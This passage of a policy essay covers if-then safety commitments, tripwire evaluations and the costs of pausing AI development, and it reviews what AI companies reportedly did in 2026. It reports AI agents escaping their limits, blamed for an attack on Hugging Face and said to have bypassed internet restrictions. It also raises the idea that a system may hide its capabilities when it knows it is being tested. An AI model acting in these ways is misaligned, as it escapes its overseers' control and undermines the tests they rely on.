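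If-then commitments are one way to deal with this. A developer names a dangerous capability in advance, such as the ability to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. It also says what it will do if tests find that capability, such as withholding the model until it has better safeguards. Mengesha and colleagues describe the tests as tripwires rather than forecasts, because nobody has to predict when the capability will arrive.

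People who disagree about the risk can therefore accept the same commitment. Suppose stopping would mean a loss of 100 units. A sceptic who sees a 1% chance that the developer will cross the threshold expects to lose 1 unit by making the commitment. Someone who is nearly sure the developer will cross it expects to lose almost 100, but presumably also thinks that going ahead would be worse.

Promises to act when a threshold is crossed work only if the parties agree on where the threshold is. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to contribute enough together to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. Thresholds for AI are even less clear. Mengesha and colleagues point out that they differ substantially between developers, and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm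 whether a model has crossed one. To make promises more credible, Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their plans in advance. They might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act.

### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Until then, it was fair to say, as Mengesha does, that the leading companies' policies contained firm commitments to halt or to withhold models. Anthropic's decision showed that such a commitment guarantees little when the company that made it can rewrite it.

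Companies did pause later in the year, though. On August 18, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, half a year after dropping its pledge. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of its agents gained internet access in September, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

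These pauses are evidence that some restraint is possible despite competition, since OpenAI stopped valuable work though no law required it to. But the two OpenAI training pauses came after agents had escaped their limits, so actual failures prompted those pauses. A better example of a tripwire came on August 7. OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. But this was less than a month after the attack on Hugging Face, and we can't tell whether the company would have been so careful without that attack.

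OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to continue, and no one outside the company verified its fixes. A developer that loses money every day it waits has a strong reason to decide that the problem is solved.

### Measures that pay at any level of risk

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor call for policies that help even if the risk is negligible, which suggests a way to avoid the argument over probabilities. One such policy might be to decide in advance who would respond if an AI model copied itself onto rented computers, and what legal power they would have to shut it down. This planning takes few resources and would also help with ordinary cyberattacks.

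The claim is right about measures that pay for themselves. If a reporting system for AI incidents costs $1 billion and prevents $1.2 billion of ordinary fraud and cybercrime, it is worth having even if the chance of a catastrophe is zero. But governments can't avoid the dispute about probability when a measure costs much more than its ordinary benefits. Suppose a stricter measure costs $100 billion, brings $20 billion in ordinary benefits and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth. The reduction in risk must then be worth more than the remaining $80 billion. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, that requires the chance of it to be above 0.8%. At the sceptics' 0.12%, the reduction is worth only $12 billion. At the worried group's 20%, it is worth $2 trillion.

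Governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk is high, as a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay suggested, because a government could adopt every cheap measure on the list and still be badly unprepared. For example, a pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues rated government capabilities against a range of AI crises. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came out best under most decision rules. But mobilising institutions was rated as decisively stopping the crisis in just 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing an AI system already in use. These figures are only illustrative, because the researchers rated just 13 of 65 capabilities and did the rating themselves.

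### When waiting gains nothing

A capability may appear without warning, or an AI system may recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. If a test misses every harmful case, passing it is no evidence of safety. A government that thinks the chance of harm is 1% is then choosing between −1 and 58.4 again, and should delay. Someone who treats a tripwire that hasn't been triggered as permission to go ahead is worse off than if there had been no tripwire.

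Harm can also spread faster than people respond. If cases of an infection double every three days and officials need two weeks to act, 100 cases become about 2,500 in that time. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13, but OpenAI did not work out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. Preparation can shorten the response, but the response may still fail if a single capability is missing. In Mengesha and colleagues' pilot, responding to some scenarios in which people lost control of an AI system required 12 of the 13 capabilities, and none of the 12 had a substitute.

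Competitors may not wait either. Suppose a rival might release the same technology whatever the government decides, and that its release would also do 10,000 units of damage if the technology is harmful. With a 1% chance of harm, delay is better than release only if the rival is less than 60% likely to go ahead. If the rival is certain to go ahead, even a perfect test is useless, because the government can't use the result to prevent the harm. This is the best argument for Anthropic's decision in February. The argument is weaker if each developer could cause a separate disaster through its own mistakes. If two developers each carry an independent 1% risk, one of them holding back roughly halves the total risk, even if the other carries on.

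The chance that a rival goes ahead isn't fixed, since one company's pause may persuade others to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace. Altman agreed in principle, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. On September 30, the day before OpenAI resumed training, Google announced a new frontier model. Google had no obligation to wait, because none of the companies had promised to pause when another did.
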